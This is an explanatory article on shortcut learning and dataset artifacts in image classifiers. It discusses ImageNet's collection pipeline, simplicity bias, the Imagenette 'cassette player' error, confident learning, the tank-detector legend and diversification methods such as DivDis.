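# Shortcut and dataset-artifact errors in image classifiers

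## How the way images are collected gives a classifier unintended cues

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "church" or "pneumonia". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn a rule from labelled examples by adjusting millions of numbers (parameters). The rule can use anything in the examples that correlates with the label, including features that are there only because of how people found, photographed, labelled or stored the images. A network may recognise cows by the grass under them, or pneumonia by the hospital that took the X-ray. One network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the photograph collection ImageNet, classed cars as cassette players. Such rules, which researchers call shortcuts, work on other images from the same source but fail on images from elsewhere.

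### Training, testing and what the test misses

Training starts from n images x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ. For each image the network computes a probability for every label on the list. A loss function turns that output into a single number that is large when the correct label got a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. An algorithm then changes the parameters θ in small steps so as to lower the average loss over the training set:

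L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

This expression depends only on the probabilities given to the correct labels, not on cows or the meaning of a word. Two parameter settings that give the correct labels the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, whichever part of the picture they depend on.

A network can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples. To check for this, developers set aside some labelled images before training and report the network's accuracy, the share of these held-out images it labels correctly. They usually choose the images at random, so the held-out images come from the same websites, cameras and search queries as the training images. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. It can detect memorisation but not a shortcut, because the unintended cues in the training images also appear in the held-out ones.

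Suppose a dataset holds 500 photographs of cows, 450 of them on grass, and 500 of camels, 50 of them on grass. The rule "grass means cow, anything else means camel" classifies 900 of the 1,000 correctly. It also scores about 90 per cent on a random tenth of the images, because the proportions there are about the same. A rule that uses the animal's shape and errs one time in ten scores about the same, since the score depends only on how often a rule agrees with the label in images from this source. On images where both animals stand on grass half the time, the grass rule drops to 50 per cent while the shape rule stays at 90.

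Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small three-layer network on images that showed either a star, always in the top right or bottom left, or a moon, always in the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images with the same layout very well. It did no better than guessing once position no longer depended on category, because it had learned to classify by position. At least three rules fit the original images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing a network on images with the original layout cannot show which of these rules it has learned.

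A classifier can learn to use JPEG compression settings as a cue to an image's class. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet's training images so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting, then trained networks on them. As they strengthened the link between setting and class, accuracy rose on test images recompressed in the same way, but it fell on the original test images once the link was strong. A developer who tested only on the recompressed images would have missed this drop.

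### Cues and shortcuts defined

Write y for the label and a for some attribute of an image, such as a grass background, a watermark or a compression setting. There is an association between the two in the training data when

P(y | a) ≠ P(y),

that is, when knowing a changes the probability of y. In the invented dataset above P(cow) is 0.5 and P(cow | grass) is 450/500, or 0.9. An attribute with such an association is an incidental cue if it is no part of what the label means. A core feature, by contrast, belongs to the labelled object itself, as buttons belong to a cassette player.

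A cue is a property of the data alone, such as grass often appearing in photos of cows. It becomes a shortcut only if two further conditions hold. First, the trained model's prediction must depend on the grass, so that changing the grass but not the cow can change the prediction. Second, the association must weaken or reverse in the data where people use the model, so that relying on it causes errors. Many associations meet neither condition. A table of how often grass and cows occur together therefore cannot establish a shortcut, which requires testing the model on altered images or images from another source.

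### ImageNet's collection pipeline

ImageNet is a good example of how these cues enter a dataset, because its creators documented each step and other researchers have since re-examined the results. Its creators announced it in 2009, and by August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, count five official versions and at least four by outsiders. "A model trained on ImageNet" typically means one trained on the 1,000-category set from the 2012 competition.

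The categories come from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges sets of synonymous English nouns in a hierarchy, with "whippet" under "dog". The organisers picked 1,000 categories so that none was an ancestor of another.

They then sent the words to several image search engines. For the whippet, they searched for "whippet" and for "whippet dog", which adds the parent category. They also repeated queries in several languages to find more images. At this point, every image was already labeled with the category whose words had retrieved it.

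People then checked the images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a description of one category, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate images. They had to select every image that contained such an object, even if the image was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority of workers selected it. The workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other categories were. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that they were not offered even closely similar classes as alternatives.

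The organisers of the ImageNet competition collected its test images separately, using a process meant to replicate the original one. A high ImageNet score is therefore designed to measure performance on images from the same source as the training images, although later researchers found some drift between the training and validation images.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, measured how ImageNet's collection procedure affects its labels. They took 10,000 validation images, ten per class, and combined each image's ImageNet label with the top five predictions of ten models, which gave about 14 candidate labels per image. They then asked annotators the original yes-or-no question about every candidate. A new group of annotators took the labels that many in the first group had accepted, chose one for each distinct object, and identified the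 main object.

More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. Models were about ten percentage points less accurate on these images than they were overall. The gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the label of any object in the image, so many of the apparent errors were correct labels for a different object.

For 650 of these images, nearly a third, most annotators named a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. Models still gave the ImageNet label far more often than a random choice among the objects would. They evidently used something in the picture to pick that label from several correct ones. For example, in photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, a military uniform is often the more prominent object. Uniforms are common in those images, but the helmet is rare in images labelled "military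 uniform". A model that combines these two patterns can recover the search term used to find the image. Tsipras and colleagues infer from accuracies that models use such cues, and call this only likely.

The yes-or-no question also let errors through. For nearly 40 per cent of the images, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet one. This happened even with images they agreed showed a single object, for which they sometimes accepted as many as ten classes. Part of the reason is lack of expertise, since few people can tell apart the 24 breeds of terrier on the list. But the question also made it easy to agree, because annotators accepted far fewer labels when they had to choose among several at once. When the search engine returned a wrong but similar object, the check was unlikely to remove it, so the content of a class depended largely on the search engine.

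*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) supports this with newer figures. Seven trained annotators reviewed the whole validation set with help from several models. About 12 per cent of the labels were judged incorrect, 33.3 per cent of the images contained objects of several classes, and 3.8 per cent contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes. The figure for several classes is higher than that of Tsipras and colleagues at least partly because these annotators had a different task, which was to draw a box around every object that stands out on first viewing. The study is limited because all seven annotators are non-experts with a European background, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them.

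Label errors, dataset artifacts and shortcuts are easily confused. A label error is a fault in a single image, such as the label "pier" on a photograph of a suspension bridge, which Volkov and colleagues corrected. A dataset artifact is a regularity across many images that comes from how people collected, labelled or stored them. For instance, the JPEG settings of ImageNet's photographs differ somewhat from class to class, although compression has nothing to do with what a photograph shows. A shortcut is a fault in the trained model, such as relying on grass to recognize cows, so that the model labels cows correctly on pasture but misses a cow on a beach. Each can occur without the others. Scattered label errors add noise but no cue, whereas repeated errors of one kind can teach the model a false rule. An artifact does no harm if the model doesn't use it. A shortcut can form without an artifact,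 as with cows, which appear on grass in photographs mostly because that is where they live.

### A second ImageNet, from captions alone

ImageNet's selection process let in wrong labels and also shaped which correctly labeled pictures were included. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested this second effect by rebuilding ImageNet without anyone judging the pictures. They started from LAION-400M, a set of 400 million images with the text that accompanied them on the web. An image qualified for a class if its text contained one of the class's WordNet terms and was similar enough to the class's name and definition. The similarity condition helps filter out texts that use the term in another sense. For example, WordNet lists "puma" as a word for the cougar, but on the web it usually refers to a brand. Shirali and Hardt measured similarity with CLIP, a network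 from OpenAI that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes.

Models trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on LAIONet. The accuracy of CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, differed by only 2 per cent between the datasets, which suggests that the drop did not occur because LAIONet's images are harder or more often mislabelled. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that CLIP may have an advantage on images chosen with its own text encoder, but they found a similar drop, of 10 to 15 points, when they selected images with a different text encoder.

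In almost two-thirds of the classes, the LAIONet images were significantly more varied than the ImageNet images of the same class, and the models did worst in the more varied classes.

Their explanation turns on what the selection could respond to. Let X be the image, Y the class, T the text and S the decision to include the image. If S depends on the text alone, then among images with the same text, inclusion carries no further information about the picture. A short caption conveys little about a picture beyond its subject, so the selected images of a class follow roughly the distribution of all its images:

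P(X | S = 1, Y = y) ≈ P(X | Y = y)

When annotators look at a picture before deciding whether to include it, S depends directly on X and the approximation can fail. Annotators keep pictures that look typical and reject odd ones.

Shirali and Hardt looked for that direct link outside LAIONet as well. ImageNetV2, a later replication of ImageNet's test set, has three versions, in which an average of 73, 85 or 93 per cent of workers had accepted each image. The version with the least agreement was the most varied and resembled LAIONet, and the stricter versions were closer to the original ImageNet. Shirali and Hardt also used restored captions for about a third of ImageNet's training images. Some captions fitted their own class badly and many other classes better, so those images were very unlikely to have been selected by text alone. When they searched LAION for the nearest match to each restored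 caption, the resulting images were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70 per cent of classes. The restored captions may be incomplete, and many had no close match, which weakens the experiments that rely on them but not the ImageNetV2 comparison.

LAION also involved some selection by image, since its makers discarded pairs whose picture and text were too dissimilar as measured by CLIP. That would, if anything, shrink the contrast. A more serious limit is that similarity within a class doesn't show which properties the images share. These may be backgrounds, camera angles, or the usual look of the object. A narrow selection gives a classifier more regularities to use, and some may be incidental.

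### Why training settles on simple cues

Most photographs contain the object as well as the cue, so the cue's presence alone does not explain why a network would depend on it. Geirhos and colleagues attribute this dependence partly to the data and partly to the way a network combines features. Cues often coincide with labels in the data for natural reasons, and larger datasets seldom remove this correlation. A classifier only has to separate the labels on its list, so any feature sufficient for that will do, and the loss has no term for learning the object's other features. With cross-entropy, there is little pressure to learn more once a simple predictor fits the data. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, the tendency of speakers to shorten words. Which feature is easiest to learn depends on the combination of architecture, data, loss and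 optimisation method. For example, a convolutional network cannot use the position rule for stars and moons because its design keeps it from classifying shapes by position.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images by placing a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. Four standard networks learned to classify these images perfectly. Shuffling the photographs among the images then left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits scrambled them. The networks had learned nothing usable from the photographs, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4 per cent accuracy.

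Networks may have relied on the digit because it was also the more reliable cue, so Shah and colleagues built artificial data in which the easy cue was less reliable. A simple threshold on one number predicted the class with 95 per cent accuracy. Other numbers predicted it perfectly, but only through seven alternating bands of values. Small networks trained on all of these numbers scored about 95 per cent and relied only on the easy one. Without it, the same networks reached 100 per cent. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs fixed the problem.

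*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that such experiments tend to mix: predictivity, or how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, or how easily a network can extract it. The researchers trained the image network ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class. When both colours were right 90 per cent of the time, the network relied more on the circle as its size increased. If the circle was large enough, the network favoured it even when it was the less reliable of the two. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may partly explain why they so often become cues. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds against land and water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background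 or removing its colour raised accuracy on birds in the wrong setting.

They also derive a formula for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Let aᵢ be the scale at which feature i enters the input and μᵢ a number that grows with its predictivity. The difference in the network's sensitivity to two features then has the sign of

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

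so the feature with the larger product aμ dominates. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time has μ ≈ 0.52. The worse feature therefore wins as soon as its scale is about 2.4 times that of the better one. For a statistically optimal classifier the scale would make no difference, and for a linear network the difference in sensitivity is always zero. The derivation needs several approximations, and the networks in real use are much deeper, though in the group's simulations extra depth made the bias larger.

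It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the early demonstrations used partly artificial images because "feature" has no general definition. In a photograph of a cow, for example, it is hard to say how many features there are or which is simplest.

The amount of training data also affects which cues a classifier learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a tradeoff between keeping the description of a rule short and keeping the description of the examples it gets wrong short. On a small dataset, a simple but unreliable cue gives the shorter total description. As examples accumulate, so do the cue's errors, until a more complex feature gives the shorter total. On the paper's partly synthetic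 benchmark, networks switched from simpler to more complex features in the order the theory predicts. This is more encouraging than Geirhos and colleagues' remark about dataset size, but the two are compatible, because a cue that is never wrong in the training data accumulates no errors, however many images from the same source are added. By Marty and colleagues' account, more data can also do harm when the complex feature that the network can learn is itself an unreliable property of the surroundings.

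Most cues in photographs appear with only part of a class; some cows stand on sand instead of grass. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) studies simple features that are predictive only for certain subgroups, and finds that networks do not entirely discard the complex features. It also cites earlier work in which researchers recovered the core features by retraining only a network's final layer on data from the target setting. A network whose predictions depend on grass may therefore still compute the cow's shape in its earlier layers.

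## Cars classed as cassette players in Imagenette

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, created Imagenette in 2019 to test ideas for vision models without waiting for a full ImageNet run. He chose ten classes that are easy to classify: tench (a freshwater fish), English springer (a dog), cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. About 70 per cent of the images are for training and 30 per cent for validation. Networks entered on the leaderboard must start from random parameters, so they learn only from Imagenette's photographs. The best entries label about 95 per cent of the validation images correctly.

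None of the ten classes is a car, so that score carries no information about what such a network does with a photograph of one. The network has to give it one of the ten labels all the same. Its last step turns a score zₖ for each class k into a probability:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The ten probabilities always add up to one, and none of them stands for "something else". They depend only on the differences between the class scores, so a class that scores five higher than each of the other nine gets a probability of 94 per cent, even if the photograph resembles nothing in the training set.

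A person asked to give a car one of Imagenette's labels would probably choose "garbage truck", the only road vehicle on the list, or "gas pump", because cars stop at pumps. The network reportedly classified cars as cassette players. No first-hand account of this error is known. The proposed cause is a hypothesis that the labels came from shopping listings, such as car-stereo advertisements that show a vehicle.

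The link blog Curated SQL quotes a former employee of the company Jetpac describing a similar error. Jetpac used to hand people a phone running AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. When people pointed the phone at their own faces, it displayed labels like "oxygen mask" or "seat belt". The competition had no class for people, but most of its photographs of masks and seat belts included a face. This is a recollection without counts or tests, but it shows how something missing from the label list can be given the label of an object that often appears with it.

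### How a car could come to predict "cassette player"

ImageNet's labels came from search queries, not from shops, so the listing hypothesis needs some adjustment. A picture from a listing could enter the class only if a search engine returned it for "cassette player" or a related query and crowd workers then agreed that it showed one. Workers would be right to accept a photograph of a dashboard with a tape deck, in which the car is an incidental cue, but they should have rejected photographs of a car's exterior. If they accepted such pictures, those labels are wrong, and enough of them would train the network to predict "cassette player" from a car alone.

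A small number of car images could be enough to cause this error. To use invented numbers, suppose that each of Imagenette's ten classes has 1,000 training images, and that 100 images in the whole training set show a car, of which 60 are labelled cassette player, 30 gas pump and 10 something else. A model given only the car would minimise its average loss by assigning a probability of 0.6 to cassette player and 0.3 to gas pump, so it should classify every car as a cassette player. The car raises the probability of that label from 0.1 to 0.6, but only 6 per cent of the cassette-player images contain a car, so someone looking through the class could easily miss the pattern.

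A real network can also detect the pump, so its label for a car on an empty road depends on how the training labels are distributed over cars with no pump or player in view. In a changed version of the invented example, 60 gas-pump images and 20 cassette-player images show a car, with the pump visible in all of the 60 and the player in none of the 20. Among images with cars, the gas-pump label is three times as common as the cassette-player label, but every car without a pump is labelled cassette player. Training would also tend to favour cassette player for a car alone. In the gas-pump photographs, the pump already predicts the label, so learning about the car lowers the loss very little, whereas the cassette-player photographs of cars contain hardly any other evidence for the label.

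The choice of ten classes may have made this error more likely. ImageNet has classes for several types of car, such as convertible and minivan, so a network trained on all 1,000 classes is penalized for labeling those images "cassette player". Howard's selection left those images out but kept the cars in the background of other images. It also left out ImageNet's classes for tape players, CD players and radios, so cassette player became the only label for anything that looks like audio equipment.

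The error could also come from a resemblance between cars and cassette players. Both tend to have smooth panels with round parts set into them, and a network that must pick one of ten labels might rely on that. This explanation does not depend on the listings or require any cars in the cassette player class.

### Tests that would settle the cause

The easiest test is to count the images in each class that show a car and record whether the class's own object is also visible. A person could do this by looking through the images, or by running an object detector and checking its detections by eye. If hardly any cassette-player images contain a car, the listing hypothesis is wrong.

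*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes a way to automate such counts for the full ImageNet. It extracts 13,090 pairs of labels from 6,622 images with more than one label, then filters them to 1,019 distinct pairs of classes that commonly occur together. When a model's wrong answer forms one of these pairs with a correct label for the image, the method classes the error as a spurious correlation. In one example, a model predicts "ski" for a photograph that shows a ski mask in front of the Alps but no skis. Such cases account for up to 15 per cent of the errors that the best models make on man-made objects. The method needs labels for both classes in a pair, so it would find nothing on Imagenette, which has no label for cars.

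A count shows only that the cue is in the data. Testing whether it causes the error requires removing the cassette-player images that show cars, retraining from random parameters, and measuring how often the new network labels a fixed set of car photographs as cassette players. The results should be compared with those of networks trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen cassette-player images. Each version needs several training runs, since even accuracy on Imagenette varies by about a percentage point between runs. If the error becomes rarer only when the images with cars are removed, those images caused it. The retrained network would still have no label for cars, so it would have to give them one of the other labels.

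Testing the network on photographs of cars with no visible stereo shows whether it uses a shortcut. If it answers "cassette player" for these photographs, it is relying on the vehicle, but if it gives that answer only for dashboards, it may be recognising the stereo, which is defensible. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) applied this kind of test to 100 ImageNet classes, using photographs that show the cue but not the class object.

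The converse test is to mask the car in cassette-player photographs that contain one, leaving the player in view. A drop in the probability of "cassette player" would mean that the prediction depended partly on the car. Because any alteration can disturb a network, the test should also include a mask of the same size over another part of the picture, for comparison. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used noise instead of a mask. Adding a small amount of random noise to the fingers in photographs of the class "band aid" lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on these images by about 42 per cent. Adding noise to the neighbouring keys in photographs of a space bar lowered accuracy by about 46 per cent.

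A quick first check is to look up "cassette player" on the *LENS Project* website, which lists the main visual concepts that a large vision model uses for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and scores the importance of each concept. For "espresso", the concepts include black coffee, foam, latte-art patterns and a handle, which the site marks as a bias. Car parts among the concepts for "cassette player" would support the listing hypothesis. Their absence would be weaker evidence against it, because a model that has learned car classes is less likely to use a cue that an Imagenette network might rely on.

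### Confident learning and the errors it misses

If exterior photographs of cars did enter the class, they are label errors, and automatic methods exist for finding those. The best known is confident learning, which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* to search ten datasets, including ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

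The method starts from a network's predicted probabilities for images on which it did not train. Where there is no separate training set, one divides the data into parts and predicts the labels of each part with a network trained on the others. Next comes a threshold for every class j: the average probability of j over the images labelled j. An image labelled i whose probability for some other class j reaches that class's threshold counts as a likely j with the wrong label. Scaling these counts gives an estimate of Q(i, j), the share of the dataset that has the given label i and the true label j. The diagonal of Q holds the correct labels, so the estimated share of errors is

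ρ = 1 − Σᵢ Q(i, i).

To pick out individual images, the method computes each image's margin, which is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other label. In a dataset of n images, it flags the ρn images with the lowest margins. A gas pump mislabelled as a cassette player might get 0.02 for cassette player and 0.90 for gas pump, giving it a margin of −0.88, which would be among the lowest.

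This procedure flagged 5,440 images in ImageNet's validation set. Northcutt and colleagues showed each one to five crowd workers, along with typical examples of the given class and the class the network predicted. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers saw the given class in the image. This check confirmed 2,916 errors, about 6 per cent of the validation set. In 1,428 of these cases a majority chose the network's label instead, and in 597 a majority found that both labels applied. The other 2,524 flagged images, nearly half, had correct labels. Many such false alarms are unusual views, such as a runway seen from the cockpit of an airliner. Deleting flagged images without looking at them therefore risks making a class even more uniform than ImageNet's annotators left it.

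A second review measured how many errors the method had missed. Experts examined one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes, plus a flagged image if the class had one, and spent about 13 times as long on each as the crowd workers had. They found errors in 41 per cent of the flagged images and 16 per cent of the unflagged ones. Unflagged images make up 89 per cent of the set, so Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of the total error rate to nearly 20 per cent. In more than half of the errors in unflagged images, both labels applied, so the given label was incomplete but not wrong.

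Confident learning can find a wrong label only when the network's prediction differs from it. In the first invented example, a network that relies only on the car gives every car 0.6 for cassette player and 0.3 for gas pump. A car exterior labelled cassette player then has a margin of +0.3 and is not flagged. A correctly labelled photograph of a car at a gas pump has a margin of −0.3 and is flagged as a possible error. Predicting on held-out images does not help, since they come from the same source. If only three or four cars had been labelled cassette player, the network would probably not have learned the rule, and the method would have had a fair chance of flagging them. The method works worst when an error is frequent and consistent enough for the network to use it as a cue.

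The statistical model behind the method also fits this case poorly. It assumes that the chance of a given wrong label depends only on the true class; Northcutt and colleagues give the example that a tiger is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player". Imagenette has no class for cars, so Q has no column for them. The label on a dashboard photograph is not wrong, since the tape deck is really there. A good result on the noisy versions of Imagenette would not show that the method can find the mislabelled cars. Howard distributes the dataset with alternative labels of which 1, 5, 25 or 50 per cent are wrong at random, and no feature of a picture predicts a random error.

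Some evidence suggests that networks learn consistent label errors. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 pretrained models on the ImageNet images whose labels the workers had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first by the original, wrong labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last place to first. The most accurate models had apparently learned patterns in the mistakes. However, the comparison probably favours networks that resemble ResNet-50, because a ResNet-50 had proposed the corrected labels. Northcutt and colleagues also leave open whether the cause is the training data, years of tuning models on this validation set, or the changed mix of labels after correction.

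In *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset by Model Consensus*, Kertész (2021) ran confident learning with ten networks on the same validation set. The number of suspected errors fell from 13,716 for SqueezeNet, the least accurate network, to 4,658 for a version of EfficientNet, the most accurate. Kertész attributes the fall to better learning, which would mean fewer false alarms, but also suspects that the largest models gain accuracy through shortcuts, such as guessing an object from its background. A model that did so would flag fewer of the labels that fit the shortcut, so the count alone cannot show which explanation is right.

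To rely less on any single network, Kertész changed a label only when at least half of the ten networks flagged it and together proposed no more than two replacements. This rule and another for discarding hopeless images changed 3,565 labels and removed 2,471 images. After a similar cleanup of the training set, two small networks gained 2 to 2.4 per cent in accuracy on cleaned data. Requiring agreement protects well against the quirks of one network, but less well against a cue in the images that all ten learned from.

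### The tench and the angler's hands

Another Imagenette class, tench, has a well-known artifact that doesn't involve label errors. Anglers like to be photographed with their catch, so most of ImageNet's pictures of tench show a person holding the fish. According to the blog AI Weirdness, researchers at the University of Tübingen trained a network on such images and had it mark the parts that mattered most for identifying a tench, and it marked human fingertips against a green background.

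The same post shows images generated for the tench class by BigGAN, a network also trained on ImageNet. In them, people hold something green and speckled, with fingers blended into its fins and no clear head or tail. These images are good evidence that hands are common in the training photographs, but they cannot show that a classifier depends on hands. The highlighted fingertips are more direct evidence of that, although a highlight only estimates what contributed to a prediction, and covering the hands would be a firmer test. *Spurious Features Everywhere* collected photographs of a harmful cue without the object for 100 classes, including tench, for which an earlier search had reported no such cues.

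Confident learning would not fix this, because a photograph of someone holding a tench is correctly labelled "tench". Pictures of cars could be deleted from the cassette-player class, but deleting the pictures with hands would remove most of the tench class. Adding photographs of tench in water and of hands holding other things would be more practical, because it would weaken the association between hands and tench. Imagenette may already include some pictures of people holding other things, such as chain saws and French horns. How well fingers predict "tench" depends on the other classes in the dataset, so a network trained on Imagenette's ten classes may not rely on fingers as much as one trained on all of ImageNet.

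## The tank detector: a doubtful story and its reconstruction

In the usual version of the best-known story about a classifier that learned the wrong thing, the US Army wanted a neural network that could find camouflaged tanks in a forest. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each, and kept the rest for testing. The network classified every test photograph correctly, but when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than guessing. Eventually someone noticed that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather rather than detect tanks.

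The story neatly illustrates why held-out images from the same source cannot expose a shortcut, and people have repeated it for more than thirty years. Fraser (1998) told it with most of the details above, then conceded that it might be apocryphal but added that "it doesn't really matter".

### The search for a source

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, thought it did matter. For *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* he collected about twenty versions, which differ on nearly everything. The event takes place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the 1991 Gulf War. The network has to tell tanks from empty forest, American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood cutouts. Sometimes the cue is the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range in the morning and the photographer returned after lunch. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, said in 2011 that the laboratory had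 developed two rolls of film differently. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote in 1992 that the tanks were photographed in sun, while Fraser had them photographed under cloud.

Writers who cite a source for the story usually cite a recent one, such as Dreyfus, who gives none. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, who did his own search for the story's origin for *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed that the Dreyfus brothers' article introduces it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". Hubert Dreyfus's book, published the same year as the article, has almost the same passage without the words "the legend of". Kaufman also thought it significant that nobody from such a project had ever come forward to correct the record.

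A real project of this kind took place in 1962 and 1963, when Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal and Randall published a paper on it in 1964, and Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither the paper nor his recollection mentions a failure. Branwen also doubts that the system could have learned overall brightness, because the researchers first applied a filter that keeps differences between neighbouring pixels and discards their absolute brightness.

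The other lead is a 2013 email from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Fredkin remembered a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, on a network trained to detect tanks in a picture of a field. He had stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim, but he did not claim that anyone had checked.

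Branwen proposes that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work, that people retelling the story turned Fredkin's question into a finding, and that secrecy kept the researchers from answering. This is plausible but unproven. Fredkin named no speaker, and he remembered a "random net", which is an odd name for a system whose weights were set by statistical estimates. A failure could also have stayed hidden in classified reports as easily as a success, although Branwen would expect some trace of one to have surfaced by now. There is good evidence that nobody can document the story, but weaker evidence that nothing like it happened. Even if Fredkin's memory is accurate, he saw a cue in two photographs and had no test of whether the network depended on it.

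An unsourced anecdote can show that a failure is possible in principle and that a certain test would miss it, but an openly invented example does that equally well. The anecdote cannot show that the failure happened, how common such failures are, or whether a remedy works, and retelling it adds no evidence. The cassette-player error has the same weakness. Collections of evidence can obscure these limits. The AI Incident Database's *Report 422* files the tank story as Incident 29, and one of the reports attached to that incident is Branwen's essay arguing that the story is a legend.

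### Making the story real

Patrick Leask, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of the company Aligned AI set out to produce the failure and described the result in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They collected photographs of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days. They used these to fine-tune, or train further, a CLIP vision transformer that had already been trained on a very large number of captioned images. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and learns how to combine information from all of them.

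They then ranked 30 training images by how strongly the classifier predicted "tank", and the ranking separated tanks from forests perfectly. To simulate use in the field, they ran the classifier on unlabelled photographs in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. In a random sample of 30 of these, the ranking no longer separated the two groups, and the "tank" end held more pictures without a tank than with one.

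Leask and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied on brightness. That is likely, given how they chose the photographs, but they report no accuracy figures and no test that changed only a picture's brightness. Bright and dark days also differ in sky colour, shadows and contrast. The experiment shows that a modern pretrained network can fail in roughly the way the legend describes when someone builds the dataset to make it fail, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

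Their second result was a way to correct the error. An algorithm searched for another rule that also explained the training labels, and trained a classifier to use it. To identify the two rules, they looked at the unlabelled photographs on which the classifiers disagreed most. The two most extreme were enough to tell the rules apart, and the second classifier sorted the unlabelled photographs correctly. A reader who asked for technical details was told that a paper was forthcoming.

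### Training classifiers to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) fully describes a method of this type, called DivDis. It uses a single network with several output "heads", each making its own prediction. Training fits every head to the labelled images and pushes the heads' predictions on a second, unlabelled set towards statistical independence.

Mere disagreement would not be enough. If one head predicts "tank" for bright pictures, a second could disagree with it on every unlabelled picture by predicting "tank" for dark ones, and would still depend only on brightness. DivDis therefore penalises mutual information, which measures how much one prediction reveals about another:

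I(ŷ₁; ŷ₂) = Σ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) log [ p(ŷ₁, ŷ₂) / (p(ŷ₁) p(ŷ₂)) ]

This penalty is zero when the heads' predictions are independent, and large when they always match or are always opposite. The full loss adds the penalty to each head's cross-entropy on the labelled images. An optional third term keeps a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label.

Choosing between the heads then requires more labels. Lee and colleagues ask a person to label the images on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most right. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, a single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert can show which to keep. They normally used 16 labels. On tasks where the cue matched the label in every training image, DivDis with four labels did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128 labels.

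The method depends heavily on whether tanks and brightness are correlated in the unlabelled images. Suppose there are 100 images, half with tanks and half bright. If brightness is unrelated to the presence of tanks, a tank head and a brightness head are independent and incur no penalty. But if 45 of the 50 tank images are bright and 45 of the 50 empty forest images are dark, their mutual information is about 0.53 bits out of a maximum of 1, and the loss penalizes the pair of classifiers the method is meant to find.

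*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measured this sensitivity on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph. It compared DivDis with D-BAT, the method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which rewards outright disagreement on the unlabelled images. DivDis did best when cue and label were unrelated in the unlabelled images, and D-BAT did best when they always conflicted. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy on other mixtures. Neither method can separate cue from label if the two still match perfectly in the unlabelled set.

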